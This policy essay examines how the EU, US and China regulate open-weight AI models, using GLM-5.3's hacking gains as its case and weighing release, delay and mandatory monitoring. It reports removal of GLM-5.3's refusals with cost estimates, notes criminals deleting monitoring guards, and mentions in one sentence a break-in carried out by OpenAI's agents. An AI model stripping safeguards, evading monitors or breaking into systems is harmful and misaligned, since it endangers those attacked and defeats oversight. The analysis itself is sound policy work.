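The EU's AI Act places duties on anyone who supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers based elsewhere. Article 53 requires technical documentation for regulators, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training material. Developers that publish the weights and other key information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements.

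The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not count a licence as open-source if, for example, it restricts use above a certain number of users or requires a separate licence for some commercial purposes. GLM-5.3's revenue clause looks similar, so the model may not qualify for the relief. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has an ordinary MIT licence, one of the most permissive in common use, and should not have this problem.

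A model loses the relief if it poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

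GLM-5.3 uses only 40 billion of its parameters for each token, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It would reach the threshold after about 42 trillion training tokens by this formula. Z.ai's model card does not give the number of training tokens, so regulators cannot tell from the card alone whether the presumption applies. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities. That would be the more sensible basis here, because GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into attacks, rose from 24.4% to 54.4% without a new base model.

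Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But if the model is open-weight, the developer can do little beyond deleting its own download page. The Act also exempts open-source developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there, unless their model poses systemic risk, so the Commission may have no local office to contact.

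Private users have almost no duties under the Act. Article 2 exempts people who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional activity from the obligations of deployers. The exemption covers someone who runs an agent to sort family photographs, but not a freelancer whose agent chases unpaid invoices, because that is professional work. The freelancer would still have few duties, because the agent's task is modest. The exemption does not affect criminal law.

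### When a modifier becomes a provider

The guidelines also say that, as a rule of thumb, someone who modifies another party's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much computation that training used, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, as Anthropic did, falls far below this threshold. Suppose each graphics card performed 10^15 calculations a second, about the most that a common data-centre card can manage at 16 bits, and the original training took 10^25 calculations.

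| | Calculations | Card-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusals | 7.9 × 10^21 | 2,200 | $4,400 |
| One third of the original training | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 926,000 | about $1.85 million |

The modifier could repeat the job about 420 times before reaching the threshold. Anthropic thought an experienced team would need only 600 hours, so such a team could repeat it more than 1,500 times.

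The guideline makes sense for its intended purpose. A small firm that fine-tunes a copy of a model on its invoices does not have to document the entire model. A threshold low enough to cover the removal of refusals would also cover that firm, since computing time does not indicate the purpose of the fine-tuning.

A rule could instead apply to anyone who publishes a model after deliberately removing its safeguards. This would target the conduct that makes such models widely available. It would need an exception for researchers, who remove safeguards to test models and may need to share the altered versions. It would also miss uploaders who hide their names. Even so, it would give hubs a clear reason to act and would not affect ordinary fine-tuning.

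### American rules, and the problem of foreign models

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of danger and keep the ability to act if they appeared. The Trump administration's 2025 *AI Action Plan* went further and encouraged American companies to release open models.

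The advice to monitor was reasonable when open models were much weaker. But it assumed the government would notice a dangerous model in time, which for an open model means before release.

State laws concentrate on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit. Neither law forbids publishing weights. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU threshold. By the formula above, GLM-5.3 would have needed more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, so it almost certainly falls outside both laws despite its hacking ability.

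A federal executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not create a licensing requirement. Thirty days of testing would be especially valuable for an open-weight model, but the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and their developers have little reason to join a voluntary American scheme.

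Restrictions on American models can increase demand for foreign ones. In June, the government limited access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 a day later, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. No evidence shows that Z.ai chose the date because of the restrictions, but customers who had lost access could immediately try an alternative that no government could switch off.

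When GLM-5.3 was announced in August, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models, according to Axios. The government has fewer options for regulating a foreign model than a domestic one. It can forbid the use of such a model on its own computers, as several states did with DeepSeek's app in 2025. It can also stop American companies from hosting the model or selling services based on it. A ban on private possession would be much harder to enforce, and a foreign attacker could ignore it.

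### China's rules

China regulates AI mainly as a service to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require providers to prevent prohibited content. They also require providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Later rules require labels on AI-generated material. Sokhansanj notes that these regulations make little distinction between open and closed models and have limited reach over a model run offline.

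The 2023 measures do not apply to organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. They therefore place extensive duties on a company that runs a chatbot in Beijing, but none on a foreigner who downloads the same company's weights. They also focus more on political content than on whether someone abroad could use the weights for hacking.

Z.ai presented its two-week delay as its own decision, not as compliance with a Chinese rule. The Chinese government could make such delays mandatory, and it is better placed than any other government to impose them on Z.ai, Alibaba and Moonshot. It would have to decide how much commercial advantage to give up, since free weights have helped these companies win users abroad.

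### The dispute over open release

Much of the argument for openness rests on marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that a claim of danger should start from the existing threat and defences, then show what an open model changes. A model that explains a chemical reaction adds little danger if textbooks already explain it. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not made this comparison.

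The test is good, but its result can change quickly. In August 2026, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cited Kimi K3's poor results on Chrome flaws as a sign that the alarm might be exaggerated. A month later, Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 on flaws in the same part of Chrome. According to Vonk, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release publicly.

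GLM-5.3 was further behind in CAISI's tests, scoring 61% on CAISI's version of ExploitBench against 100% for the best American result. But CAISI also called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. Both organisations tested the American models with their safeguards off, and only vetted users can get those versions. So for most attackers, the realistic alternative to GLM-5.3 was an older open model or a closed model that might refuse their requests and get them reported.

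If a regulator compares each new model only with the last open one and allows it to be slightly more dangerous, small steps can add up to a large increase in danger that no single assessment would have approved. The regulator could avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the tools available in 2024.

Concentration of power is a separate concern, because if only a few companies hold the strongest models, they decide who may use them and for what. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after American models declined to help it investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen mentions a software maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own code. Casper and colleagues also count close study by independent researchers among the main benefits of open weights.

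Gladstein (2026), in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, draws on human rights work to argue for open-weight models. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record on a company's servers, where a government can demand it or a spy can steal it. Hosted services also usually require a bank card, which excludes many people under authoritarian rule. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, and gives examples such as apps for the families of political prisoners.

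These are strong reasons to protect private use, though they apply less directly to the largest models. Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough for the agents that activists need. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB in its most compressed version, so a dissident cannot run it on a laptop. Activists also do not need a model that can break into a browser to plan a protest. But developers use large models to train small ones, so restricting the large ones could eventually leave activists with worse tools.

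Opponents of unrestricted release reply that a government can delay a harmless model and release it later, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once it is out. This supports caution when the possible harm is very large, but it does not settle every case, because a delay also leaves defenders without a tool, and a company or government that gains exclusive control of powerful AI may not give it up.

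The evidence supports treating models differently according to their abilities. A model that can draft letters and manage files should be available to download without conditions. For a model that can carry out serious attacks once its refusals are removed, a period of independent testing before release would give defenders time to prepare, at little disadvantage to the public. The decision is harder if the tests confirm the danger. Refusing publication would be justified only if the model added a great deal to what attackers could already get, and even then it would only delay the danger, since smaller models tend to catch up.

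### Requiring monitoring on private machines

A government that could not stop a model from spreading might pass a law requiring every private agent to run under an approved guard that reports suspicious actions to an authority. Sokhansanj rejects this idea as impractical and as a violation of individual rights. Both objections hold up, given what the law would require.

If a million people each ran an agent that took 200 actions a day, and the guard wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless actions, the authority would receive 400,000 false reports every day. That error rate is far better than that of most guards tested so far. Each report might contain part of a private email, a medical record or a lawyer's file. Criminals would delete the guard or install an agent program from a country that did not require one, so the authority would learn very little about them while collecting detailed records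 about people who obeyed the law.

Checking compliance would be just as intrusive. Officials would have to search homes and computers to find offline agents. Building the check into graphics cards would avoid the searches, but it would let whoever controlled the cards see everyone's work.

European governments have had a similar argument about scanning private messages. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could force messaging services to scan for child abuse material. After more than three years of dispute, the member states agreed in November 2025 on a position without compulsory scanning. Monitoring an agent would reveal more than scanning messages for known images, because an agent may read everything its owner reads.

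Sokhansanj instead proposes an "ethical runtime environment", a layer of protective software around the model that owners can configure or switch off. A therapist could block answers that might harm a vulnerable patient, and a parent could set limits for a child. The software would also check that nobody had secretly replaced the model with a malicious copy, but owners could still modify the model themselves. If the model crossed one of the owner's limits, the software would stop it until the owner allowed it to continue.

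This would help owners who want protection, but nobody has yet built the full system that Sokhansanj describes. A legal duty could still make simpler protection more common. The law could require companies that sell agent programs to include a guard and basic limits that are on by default but that owners can remove. Inspectors can check products on sale without entering anyone's home, and many people never change default settings.

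Sokhansanj also suggests watching public software projects instead of private machines. Open-source developers publish their code, training data and plans, so a community group could spot a dangerous project early and warn others. Such a group would miss anyone working in private. It might also frighten legitimate researchers if it started passing information to the police, so Sokhansanj wants developers and users to run it.

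Compulsory monitoring has a more limited use in individual cases. A court can authorise the police to monitor a particular suspect's computer, and American courts sometimes require offenders to accept monitoring software as a condition of release. Such an order applies to one named person, is based on stated reasons and can expire. An offender could still buy a second laptop, but using it would breach the order, and a probation officer who found it would not need to prove what an AI agent on it had done.
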